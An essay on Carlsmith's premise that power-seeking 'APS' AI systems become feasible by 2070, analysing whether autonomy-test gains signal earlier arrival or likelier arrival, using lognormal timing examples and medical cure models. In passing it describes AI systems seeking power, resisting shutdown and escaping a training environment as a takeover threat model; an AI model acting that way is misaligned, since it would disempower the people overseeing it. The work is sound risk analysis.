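# Do autonomy test results make powerful AI agents more likely to arrive, or only likely to arrive sooner?

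## What a dated capability premise says

Existential risk from power-seeking AI is the possibility that AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended will permanently take away humanity's power over its own future. Writers who take the risk seriously tend to argue in steps, and the first step is often a forecast that, by a named year, people will be able to build AI systems with a stated ability at a price somebody can pay. Such a forecast is a *dated capability premise*.

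A dated capability premise combines a claim about what AI systems will be able to do with a claim about when. Since the best-known premises of this kind appeared, AI systems have improved quickly on tests of how long they can work without help and what they know about their own circumstances. Such evidence can bear strongly on one claim and only slightly on the other, so its support for each should be assessed separately.

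The example to work with comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out what the philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, calls "a leading formulation" of the argument. It has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build "APS systems": AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
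2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways turn out much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and do more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
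6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly an event that drastically lowers how good the future can realistically be.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability and multiplied them to get about 5% in 2021 (he had raised this to above 10% by May 2022). Most of his report deals with premises 2 to 5. He wrote only a few pages on the first, mainly definitions, which determine which test results are relevant to that premise.

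### The three properties

An AI system has *advanced capabilities*, in Carlsmith's sense, if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world when done very well. His examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion. The system may consist of many smaller ones working together, but it must be able to automate the tasks more or less fully. A Go program that beats every human player would not qualify, because playing Go well doesn't give anyone much power.

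The condition requires ability at only "some set of tasks", and Carlsmith said that it does not require human-level AI, superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI). He preferred to err towards including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in large numbers. This makes the first premise easier to satisfy by 2070 and the later ones harder, because a system can meet the condition and still be unable to disempower anybody. He also admitted that the standard is imprecise, because which tasks confer power will change as technology and society change.

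*Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of an objective, on the basis of a model of the world. Carlsmith's main examples are human, such as someone who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, or who works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then does so. Among machines, he counted DeepMind's board-game programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero; its later program MuZero, which learns its own model of the game; and, as far as he understood them, various self-driving cars. He did not count thermostats, bottle caps or forest fires.

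Carlsmith left two cases open. AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the video game StarCraft, executes long and flexible strategies, but he could not tell whether it does anything close to representing their long-term consequences and acting on them. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text-prediction model, raises a similar puzzle, because such a system might plan internally while it produces text, and the text alone may not show whether it does. To qualify, a system has to choose its outputs in order to reach an objective of its own, and a model can write an excellent business plan on request without doing that.

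Carlsmith's standard for planning deliberately allows for different mechanisms. A system qualifies if its internal processes are close enough to planning that an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. It does not need long-term goals, an explicit formula for its objective, or any way to act in the world beyond answering questions.

A system has *strategic awareness* if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. As a rough check, Carlsmith suggested asking what the system could expect if it gained extra computing power, and what would follow if it resisted being shut down. A strategically aware system could answer these questions about as well as a person can, and would use the same knowledge when it makes plans. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it models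 only the Go board. Self-driving cars probably don't either. A system like GPT-3 might have the knowledge and still not qualify if it didn't use it in planning.

The premise requires all three properties together, though not necessarily in one program. Carlsmith imagined a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with four separate systems. One predicts earnings, another proposes plans, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into smaller jobs. Together the systems plan strategically, even if none of them does so alone.

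### The 65%, and the year 2070

Carlsmith put the probability of the first premise at about 65%. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but anything under 10% struck him as "weirdly confident". He based the figure mainly on his own judgment of where AI was heading, informed by work at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion, and he invited readers with other forecasts to substitute their own. He also listed three data points alongside the figure.

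The first was a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy. Cotra used the human brain as an anchor for estimating how much computation the hardest human tasks require, then extrapolated trends in machine learning to estimate when training a system on that scale would become affordable. The model put the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070 at more than 65%, defining it as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds the model's assumptions largely correct but concludes that its timeline, centred on the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible", because the discussion has moved to earlier dates.

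Carlsmith next cited figures from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In April 2021, its users' median forecasts were a 54% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040 and a date of 2038 for the first publicly known AGI.

The last of the three data points, a survey of experts, is the shakiest. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, about a fifth of those they contacted. They asked most of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The averaged forecast reached 50% after 45 years. A smaller group was asked when machines could do every *occupation* by the same standard, and their forecast reached 50% only after 122 years, which is hard to reconcile with the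 first.

The survey had a second problem. Some respondents were asked for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, such as 50%, and others for its probability within a fixed number of years. Both kinds of answer are points on the same probability curve, yet they differed in every forecasting question. This is probably why Carlsmith reported the forecasts for 2066, fifty years after the survey, in pairs: above 30% or above 50% for high-level machine intelligence, and 3% or 10% for full automation of labour, depending on the question's form. He called the experts' views "notably inconsistent" and advised against giving the specific numbers much weight.

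None of these sources forecasts APS systems. Cotra defines her milestone by its effects on the world. The survey's milestone, high-level machine intelligence, requires AI to outperform humans at every task, while Carlsmith's definition of APS systems requires this only at some tasks. On ability alone, then, APS systems should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But the survey's definition doesn't require planning or strategic awareness, and an economy could conceivably automate a great deal with systems that have neither. The 65% is best read as one informed person's estimate, to which the other three forecasts are only loosely related.

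Carlsmith chose 2070 only to keep vividly in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He added that the main arguments do not require the systems to arrive within any particular period. Timing can still affect how much we can learn about the dangerous systems from today's, because the sooner the dangerous ones arrive, the more they will probably resemble what exists now.

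However, Carlsmith noted that his probabilities were specific to 2070, and that they would be higher for a later date or if we simply assumed that someone develops sufficiently advanced systems. His 65% is a *deadline probability*, the chance that APS systems become possible by a given year. He gave no figure for the *probability of eventual arrival*, the chance that they become possible at any date. The remaining 35% therefore covers both futures in which APS systems become feasible after 2070, for example in 2085 or 2150, and futures in which they never do.

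Elsewhere in the report he wrote that people will likely be able, at some point, to create artificial agents that rival or exceed human abilities, unless catastrophe, deliberate choice or some other disruption of science prevents it. This suggests he would have put most of the 35% on "later". But a reader who thinks the project might never succeed could accept the same 65% and put most of the remainder on "never".

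### Possible, built, deployed

The first premise is that building APS systems will be "possible and financially feasible". Thorstad labels it "Possibility". Carlsmith did not set a price for "financially feasible" or say whose budget he had in mind, but a method that needed more computing power than any company or government could buy would not satisfy the premise.

If every leading laboratory knew how to build an APS system and could afford to, but none chose to, the first premise would be true and the rest of the argument would not follow. Carlsmith thought this was a real possibility. Collections of specialised systems might do most of the valuable work, leaving few developers with a reason to build strategic planners, and worry about the risks might also deter them. He accounts for this uncertainty in his second premise, which concerns incentives.

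Deployment comes later still. Carlsmith used the word for the point when a system leaves development and testing and gains real influence in the world, even if only through people following its instructions. He treated this as a single moment for simplicity, but granted that it can be gradual. OpenAI, for example, first gave GPT-3 to a limited set of users through an interface the company still controlled. Deployment can also happen without anyone deciding on it. If a system escaped its training environment and gained influence outside it, Carlsmith would call that "unintentional deployment".

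Forecasters also have to distinguish these events, and survey designers take care to do so. Grace and colleagues defined full automation by whether machines "could be built" to do each occupation, regardless of whether employers would use them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey, used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Its instructions also had respondents assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption excludes one way the systems might never arrive, so the answers don't give the overall probability that they will.

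The distinction also affects test results, because researchers can only test systems that already exist. A high score shows that the tested ability is possible and that at least one developer could pay for it. A low score shows much less, because the ability may be unattainable or may emerge in the next training run.

### Two kinds of test

An *autonomy evaluation* measures how long or complex a task an AI system can complete without human help. Researchers give the system a goal and tools, such as a computer it can run programs on, then let it work alone and check the result. They can compare different tasks by recording how long each takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in that human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would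 take a professional two hours, however long the model itself takes.

Autonomy test results bear on two clauses of Carlsmith's premise. They are evidence about advanced capabilities to the extent that the tested tasks resemble the ones he listed, such as research, engineering and hacking. Even on those tasks, finishing a professional's work half the time falls well short of outperforming the best professionals.

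Autonomy test results are also evidence about agentic planning. Long tasks usually have many steps that depend on one another. If a system keeps working towards a goal, notices its mistakes and changes course, it is hard to predict without treating it as a planner, and Carlsmith's standard requires no more than that. He did warn against moving too quickly from "people do this by planning" to "a machine that does this must plan", an inference that he thought had a poor track record. AlphaStar, for example, played StarCraft well without anyone being sure that it plans, though one might have expected the game to require high-level planning. When a system works for long stretches in unfamiliar surroundings, there is less room for such doubt, but some remains.

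A *situational-awareness test* measures how well a model knows what it is and what circumstances it is in, and how well it can use that knowledge. Researchers might ask the model whether it is a human or an AI system, or whether its current conversation is a test or ordinary use by a customer. They might also give it a task that it can do only by using facts about itself. Alongside Carlsmith's premises, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment.

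Question-and-answer tests of a model's knowledge about itself overlap only partly with Carlsmith's condition of strategic awareness. A system can hardly work out what would happen if it resisted being turned off without knowing that people can turn it off. But it could know that and still have no useful idea of what more computing power, money or influence would bring it. Such tests also show only what a model knows, while the condition requires it to plan with that knowledge.

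### One rise in scores, two readings

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, reported that one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for a milestone called the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reason for the change was a switch to a newer version of the time-horizon measurements made by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for autonomy.

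That appears to be an update about timing, since the forecaster already expected such a system and now expects it about a year and a half earlier. Someone who had doubted that current methods could ever produce one might conclude from the same measurements that they probably can. Both would then report a higher chance of arrival by a given year, and that number alone wouldn't show which of them had changed their mind about *when* and which about *whether*. Carlsmith's 65% could be revised in the same two ways. Rising scores may suggest earlier arrival in the futures where APS systems come anyway, or a smaller share of futures where they never come, and these two changes would have very different effects on the probability of arrival by a date as distant as 2070.

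## How an earlier expected date changes the probability of meeting a deadline

If APS systems become possible by 2070, they have become possible at some date. The futures in which they arrive by 2070 are therefore a fraction of the futures in which they arrive at all, and a deadline probability is always the product of two numbers:

*deadline probability = probability of eventual arrival × share of the conditional timing distribution that falls before the deadline*

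The *conditional timing distribution* gives the probability of each arrival year, assuming the systems do arrive. Suppose someone thinks the systems have a 90% chance of ever arriving and, if they do, an 80% chance of arriving by 2070. The probability that they arrive by 2070 is then 72%. The remaining 28% is an 18% chance that they arrive later and a 10% chance that they never arrive.

Evidence that APS systems will arrive sooner also makes them more likely to arrive by a given date if it moves some of the probability from after that date to before it. For example, someone might be certain that APS systems will arrive eventually, but move their best guess from 2075 to 2065. Some of the probability they had placed after 2070 would then fall before it, so they would consider arrival by 2070 more likely than they did before.

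Evidence about timing can raise the probability of arrival before 2070 by no more than the probability a reader had assigned to later arrival. Carlsmith's 65% is compatible with many pairs of values for eventual arrival and timing. A reader who is certain of eventual arrival must put 65% of the timing distribution before 2070, which leaves 35% for "later". A reader who gives eventual arrival 90% must put about 72% of the distribution before 2070, which leaves 25% for "later" and 10% for "never". A reader who gives it 70% must put about 93% before 2070, which leaves 5% for "later" and 30% for "never". Strong evidence that the systems will come soon, if they come at all, could raise these readers' 65% to as much as 100%, 90% and 70% respectively.

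### An illustrative calculation

The numbers here are illustrative. They show how the formula behaves and are not a forecast.

We count the years to arrival from the end of 2026, so the end of 2030 is four years away and the end of 2070 is 44. We assume that the waiting time, if the systems arrive, follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the number of years follows a bell curve. This distribution suits waiting times because it excludes negative values and allows for waits far longer than anyone guessed. It also treats errors as ratios, so arrival in less than half the median time is as likely as arrival after more than twice the median time.

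The log-standard deviation sets the width of the distribution. In this example it is 1, which puts 80% of the probability within a factor of about 3.6 of the median. For a median of 20 years, that range is about 5.5 to 72 years.

To find the share of eventual arrivals that falls before a deadline, we divide the years available by the median, take the natural logarithm, divide that by the log-standard deviation, and look up the result in a table of the normal distribution. For a 2070 deadline, 44 years away, and a median of 20 years, the ratio is 2.2, its logarithm is 0.79, and the table gives about 78%. We then multiply that share by the probability of eventual arrival, here 90%, to get the probability of arrival by the deadline. In the results below, we round only at the end.

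| Median wait | Share by end of 2070 | Deadline probability, 2070 | Share by end of 2030 | Deadline probability, 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 years (2066) | 54% | 48% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 years (2046) | 78% | 71% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 years (2036) | 93% | 84% | 18% | 16% |
| 5 years (2031) | 98.5% | 89% | 41% | 37% |

The range of medians is plausible. A graph in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* shows the average Metaculus forecast of the time remaining until AGI falling from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period.

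Cutting the median time to arrival from 40 years to 20 adds 22 percentage points to the probability of arrival by 2070. Cutting it from 20 to 10 adds 13 points, and from 10 to 5 adds only 5. An earlier date raises the probability only by moving possible arrivals from after the deadline to before it, and by the last step few remain to be moved. Even a median of one year would leave the probability at 90%, because changing the timing alone cannot raise it above the probability of eventual arrival.

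The same three halvings add about 4, 11 and 21 percentage points to the probability for 2030, so each halving adds more than the last, whereas for 2070 each adds less. If someone already expects APS systems in the 2030s, further evidence that they will arrive sooner can still greatly change their view of a 2030 premise while barely changing their view of the 2070 premise.

Doubts about eventual arrival lower the chance of arrival by 2070 more when the median is shorter. If the probability of eventual arrival drops from 90% to 70%, the probability of arrival by 2070 falls from 48% to 38% with a median of 40 years. With a median of 5 years, it falls from 89% to 69%, nearly the full 20 points. Two people who both expect the systems around 2031, if they come, can still disagree sharply about 2070 because they disagree about whether the systems will ever arrive or about how much confidence to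 place in the expected date.

### Wider spreads and ambiguous medians

A larger log-standard deviation means less confidence in the date. Doubling it to 2 widens the 80% range for a median of 20 years from 5.5–72 years to about 1.5–260 years. With the wider range, the share of the timing distribution that falls before the end of 2070 is 52%, 65%, 77% and 86% for the four medians, and the share before the end of 2030 is 12%, 21%, 32% and 46%. Multiplying the 2070 figures by 90% gives 47%, 59%, 69% and 78%.

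A wider spread moves probability away from the median in both directions, which raises the chance of meeting a deadline before the median and lowers the chance of meeting one after it. Both chances also change less when the median moves. Shortening the median from 40 years to 5 adds 31 percentage points to the chance of meeting the 2070 deadline, compared with 40 points under the narrower spread.

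An earlier median does not always raise the probability of meeting a distant deadline. A forecaster might start with a median of 20 years and a log-standard deviation of 1. After seeing surprising test results, they halve the median to 10 years, but they also conclude that they understand the subject less well than they thought, so they double the log-standard deviation. Their probability of arrival before 2070 falls from 78% to 77%, while their probability of arrival before 2030 rises from 5% to 32%. Forethought recommends this sort of wide distribution because experts have continued to disagree even as nearly all of them shortened their forecasts.

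Reported medians can mislead in another way. The medians in the table assume that the systems arrive. Forecasters often answer a different question, namely by what year the chance of arrival reaches 50%, with "never" counted among the possibilities. For a conditional median of 20 years and a 90% probability of eventual arrival, the overall chance reaches 50% only after 23 years, at the end of 2049. If the probability of eventual arrival is 60%, it takes until 2079. Below 50% there is no such year. So a forecaster who becomes more confident that the systems will arrive at all will report an earlier 50% date, even if their view of the timing hasn't changed. (An average date would be worse still, since any chance of "never" makes the average wait infinite.)

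### The same structure in medicine

Statisticians have dealt with a problem of this form since the 1940s. After cancer treatment some patients relapse and others never do, and researchers want to know how large the second group is. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, trace the standard model to work by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. The *mixture cure model* divides a population into "susceptible" subjects, who will have the event sooner or later, and "cured" subjects, who never will:

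*share still without the event at time t = (1 − p) + p × S(t)*

Here p is the susceptible share of the population, and S(t) is the fraction of susceptible subjects who have not had the event by time t. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives the share of the population who have had the event by time t, which is p × (1 − S(t)). This is the deadline formula, with p as the probability that the technology ever arrives. A cured patient corresponds to a technology that never arrives.

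The event can also be non-medical. *Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2019) lists the time until someone marries, has a first child, finds a job, buys a product or learns a task. Each of these events never happens for some people.

Statisticians call the "whether" part of the model *incidence* and the "when" part *latency*. *A Multiple Imputation Approach to Distinguish Curative From Life‐Prolonging Effects* (2026) fits a separate regression to each, because a treatment may cure more patients or only delay the event in those it doesn't cure. Either effect could leave more patients free of disease three years into a trial. Similarly, a higher chance of powerful AI agents arriving by 2030 could mean that they are more likely to arrive at all, or only that they are likely to arrive sooner.

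### Why "never" and "late" look alike

When a study ends, some subjects will not have had the event. Statisticians call these subjects *censored*. They include all of the cured subjects and any susceptible subjects who needed more time, and nothing in the records shows which are cured and which are susceptible.

If the table's second row describes 1,000 imaginary patients, 900 are susceptible, with a median wait of 20 years, and 100 are cured. About 952 are still free of the event after four years, and about 294 after 44 years, which is nearly three times the number cured. An estimate that treats everyone left at the end as cured will therefore be too high whenever the study stops early. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2018) point out in *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* that most of the methods then available had this problem.

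Studying more patients would not show how many will eventually relapse. Suppose that 30% of a very large group have relapsed by the end of a study. Perhaps only those 30% were ever going to relapse, or perhaps everybody will and 70% haven't yet. Every susceptible share in between fits the data equally well, because the possibilities differ only in what happens after the study ends. For any such share, dividing the observed curve by it gives the proportion of susceptible patients who had relapsed by each point in the study, and the rest relapse later.

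Maller and Zhou showed in 1992 that long enough follow-up solves the problem. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024) restates their result: if follow-up can last at least as long as the longest time a susceptible subject might take to have the event, the share who have had it by the end of the study converges on the true susceptible share as the sample grows. In practice nobody knows that longest time, so researchers look for a plateau, a long flat stretch at the end of the survival curve where events have stopped. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a leukaemia trial, where the curve is still falling if the data are cut off at one year but is flat with more than seven years of data, with no events for over a year before the end.

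However, a survival curve can plateau even when no patient is cured. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, simulated 5,000 patients in two equal groups. None were cured, but the risk of the event rose and fell in waves. Follow-up ended for each patient at a random moment between times 2 and 3, which happened to be in a trough, and both survival curves flattened at around 55 to 60%. Maller and Zhou's tests wrongly indicated that a cured group existed and that follow-up was long enough, and a mixture cure model put the cured share at 56% in one group and 54% in the other. When Putter and Andersen extended follow-up to between times 6 and 7, the curves flattened again near 25%, and the tests gave the same wrong results.

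They concede that the wave pattern looks contrived. It is less contrived for a technology, which might advance in bursts separated by decades of stagnation. A forecaster could easily mistake one of those stagnant periods for the permanent end of progress.

Putter and Andersen also construct two models with identical survival curves, although a patient characteristic doubles the odds of cure in one and halves them in the other. Only the labels differ, because two-thirds of patients with the characteristic never experience the event in either model. In the model where the characteristic lowers the odds of cure, this includes half of the patients with it who are labelled uncured.

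### What assumptions can and cannot buy

Researchers who can't wait can assume something about the shape of the curve. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues distinguish between whether a model is identifiable in its mathematical form and whether its parameters can be estimated reliably from data. A mixture cure model with a lognormal waiting time is mathematically identifiable, because no two combinations of susceptible share, median and spread produce exactly the same curve over all time. But estimating these parameters reliably also requires long follow-up.

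The lognormal example shows that assuming a particular distribution of waiting times may do little to separate the probability of eventual arrival from its timing. One model has a 90% probability of eventual arrival, a median wait of 20 years and a log-standard deviation of 1. Another has a 50% probability, a median wait of 11.3 years and a log-standard deviation of 0.8. Their cumulative curves stay within about half a percentage point of each other for the first ten years, and both reach 22% at the end of 2036. By the end of 2070, the first reaches 71% and the second 48%. A very large study could in principle tell them apart after ten years, but only if the waiting times really were lognormal, because small departures from that shape would hide the difference.

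A more flexible method assumes a shape only for the tail of the distribution, which holds the longest waits. Suppose the share of subjects who have had the event rises from 40% halfway through a study to 50% at the end. If the number of susceptible subjects still waiting falls in inverse proportion to time, it halves between those two points. The 10% who had the event in the second half therefore equal the share still waiting at the end, so the susceptible share is 60%. If the number falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time, the same data imply 74%.

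Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom estimate the rate of decline from the last part of the curve and then extrapolate in this way. Their method requires a heavy tail, meaning one that thins slowly, and even then its estimate of the susceptible share converges on the true value only as the follow-up period grows without limit. *Non-parametric cure models through extreme-value tail estimation* (2025) proposes a related method for a different class of tails. With both methods, the researcher has to choose the class of tail before seeing any of the late events that could show whether the choice was right.

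A lognormal distribution has no longest possible wait, so no study is strictly long enough, and statisticians accept a tolerance instead. Silva-Resende and colleagues cite one practical standard, under which researchers wait until fewer than 10% of the patients who will eventually die of the cancer are still alive. They also provide a way to calculate how many more years of observation a chosen tolerance requires. In the arrival example, the 10% standard means waiting 18 years if the median is 5 years and 72 years if it is 20. With a median of 20 years and the wider spread, it means waiting about 260 years.

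Early results can also be wrong in ways that are hard to correct for. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a reanalysis of six cancer trials, each at two lengths of follow-up. The cure models' early estimates of average survival sometimes differed meaningfully from the later ones, and the direction of the difference was not predictable.

### AI has only one history

The analogy with patients explains why a period without APS systems can't show whether they will ever arrive, but it doesn't give us a way to estimate the probabilities. Researchers in a cancer study observe many patients, so they can measure how long relapses take and estimate the share of patients who are susceptible from where the survival curve flattens. AI development is a single case in which the event hasn't happened, so the 90% in the example can only be a degree of belief.

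In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy treated each year since 1956 as a trial that might have produced AGI and didn't. He deliberately ignored what AI research had achieved in that time. He estimated the chance of success in the first year of work from reference classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and favoured values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He also started with a 10% or 20% probability that AGI is impossible, and updated it on the failures up to 2020.

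In that update, a long wait counts strongly against eventual arrival only for someone who expected success early. Applying Davidson's rule to the 64 years of failure raises a 20% starting probability of "impossible" to 94% if the first year had a 1 in 2 chance of success. The probability rises to only 29% if that chance was 1 in 100, and to 23% if it was 1 in 300, his central value.

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) is about how people should update their beliefs during a search that may fail. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a letter is in a desk with ten drawers, and it is equally likely to be in each. If the first five drawers are empty, the chance that it is in the desk falls to 82%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 9% to 16%. Similarly, as years pass without a technology arriving, someone can become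 slightly less sure that it will ever arrive but think it more likely to arrive in the next year.

In *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, a 2011 LessWrong forum discussion, participants applied this reasoning to AI, again starting from 90%. If arrival is equally likely in every year from 2000 to 2100, reaching 2050 without AI arriving lowers the probability of eventual arrival only to about 82%, and reaching 2090 lowers it to 47%. With a bell curve centred on 2050 and a standard deviation of ten years, the probability is also 82% in 2050 but falls to 17% by 2070. With an exponential distribution averaging 50 years, which has a long tail, it is still 69% in 2070.

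The lognormal example behaves the same way. If 2070 ends without APS systems, someone who began with a median of 20 years should lower their probability of eventual arrival from 90% to 66%, and someone who began with a median of 5 years should lower it to 12%.

Unlike a statistician who sees only whether each patient has relapsed, AI forecasters can observe intermediate progress, including scores on autonomy tests, before APS systems arrive. Those observations may narrow the range of likely arrival dates or show that a suspected obstacle doesn't exist, but forecasters still need an argument that connects the scores to APS systems.

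The formula also leaves open whether its two factors are independent, and there is reason to think they aren't. Putter and Andersen object to cure models partly because they find it odd to model "never" directly, without asking what happens instead to patients who don't relapse. In data on 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, a cure model suggested that patients over 30 were somewhat more likely to be cured of relapse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. An analysis that also tracked deaths suggested, more plausibly, that the older patients were more likely to die before they could relapse. Statisticians call events that prevent the one being studied *competing risks*.

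A technology may never arrive because a catastrophe or a lasting ban stops it first. Suppose, for illustration, that such an event has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. A system that needs 40 more years of work then has an 82% chance of arriving, and one that needs only 10 has a 95% chance. In that case, evidence that the work will take less time also raises the probability that the system will ever arrive, because there is less time for a catastrophe or ban to stop it.

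## What could keep such systems from ever arriving, and what test scores say about it

A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that APS systems never arrive may have any of several futures in mind. It might be impossible for machines to have the required abilities, or possible only at a cost that nobody will ever be able to pay. Governments might ban the work permanently, or a catastrophe might end it. Rising scores on autonomy tests are good evidence against some of these futures but almost no evidence against others.

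Many sceptics instead think that today's methods won't produce such systems and that somebody has to invent better ones first. This is usually a claim about when such systems will arrive, not whether they will, unless the sceptic also thinks that nobody will ever find the better methods.

### Proofs of impossibility

The main reason to think machines could have these abilities in principle is that people have them. Davidson calls a human "an existence proof for a generally intelligent system". Someone who thinks no machine could match a human has to name something that brains can do and machines can't. The published mathematical arguments concern particular ways of building AI and don't identify any such thing.

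In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". This is strictly a claim about how much computation the task needs, because a problem is intractable if the computation it needs grows so fast with its size that no realistic amount of computing power can keep up.

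Their proof imagines an engineer who has examples, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. The engineer must find a program, below a fixed length, that picks a suitable behaviour noticeably more often than random choice would. Anyone who could always do this could also solve a problem that complexity theorists already regard as intractable. That problem is to tell whether some short, fast program predicts a set of data perfectly or no short program does much better than guessing. To solve it, one could run the engineer's method on the data and check whether the resulting program beat chance. So, they argue, no efficient method of that kind exists.

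*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The proof requires a method to work on data from any source a computer can sample efficiently, but an engineer only needs it to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured; chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method might learn these patterns well and still fail on the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is extremely hard to reverse. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no one can train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks work well. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

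He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. A repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for the fact that some learning methods suit some kinds of data unusually well. Nobody has shown whether a good enough method for learning human behaviour exists.

Autonomy scores can hardly test this argument, because van Rooij and colleagues expected impressive systems despite it and described any built in the near future as "at best decoys". But Carlsmith's premise doesn't require human-like cognition, so a decoy that outperformed the best human hackers would still have advanced capabilities in his sense.

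Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, make a claim that comes closer to predicting test results. A language model processes its prompt as N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of d numbers. Its most computationally demanding operation takes about N² × d steps, however hard the question is. On the small Llama model they measured, every prompt of 17 tokens took exactly 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations. They conclude that neither a language model nor an agent built on one can correctly carry out a task that needs more steps than this limit allows. They also conclude that a second agent could not, in general, check the first one's work. For instance, confirming by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others.

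One of their main examples of a task that can exceed the limit, multiplying two large matrices, doesn't exceed it by their own count. The multiplication takes about n³ steps for matrices with n rows and n columns, but a prompt that writes out both matrices contains at least 2n² numbers, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is already more than n³. This objection doesn't apply to the examples whose step counts grow exponentially. However, professionals can't compare 10¹⁷ routes by hand either, and autonomy evaluations consist of tasks that people can finish.

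The limit also applies to a single pass through the model. A model makes a new pass for every token it produces, so one that reasons at length before answering does far more computation. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps enough, because each pass has the same limit and the number of reasoning tokens is too small for many complex tasks, but they describe this as an intuition they have not yet analysed rigorously. They also accept that several language models working together can do more than one can. An agent with access to a computer can also write a short program to do the long calculation.

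If Sikka and Sikka are right, success on sufficiently complex tasks should stay near zero as models improve. They didn't translate "sufficiently complex" into hours of human work, so no particular score would refute them. METR's measured time horizons rose from about three and a half hours for a model released in August 2025, the month after the paper, to at least 16 hours for one evaluated in March 2026. Any ceiling on the kinds of task METR uses is therefore higher than a reader of the paper might have guessed.

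### Possible but never affordable

AGI might require an enormous but finite amount of computation. For comparison, Davidson uses his colleagues' rough estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in its first 30 years, and that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹. OpenAI needed about 3 × 10²³ to train GPT-3. If producing AGI required rerunning evolution, developers would need more than 10¹⁷ times as much computation as GPT-3.

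Even that would not necessarily keep such systems from ever arriving. The price of computation fell by 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, and at that rate price falls alone would close the gap in about another century, unless prices stop falling first.

Research effort could also run short, so that AGI is possible but for practical purposes never arrives. One version of Davidson's model assumes that each 1% increase in all the AI research ever done has the same chance of producing AGI. Once the number of researchers stops growing, each further 1% takes longer than the last. If that number grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, a forecaster in 1956 should have put the chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years at 41%. With growth of 12.9% a year, the chance is 28%.

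If this hypothesis is right, scores should rise while budgets grow and level off once budgets stop growing. Companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on AI, so the rise in scores so far fits the hypothesis about as well as it fits the view that APS systems are close. We would learn more from how much each further gain costs than from the gain itself.

### Waiting for new methods

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, is probably the best-known critic of current methods. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, September 2026). He works on other kinds of AI himself, so his criticism doesn't imply that such intelligence will never exist.

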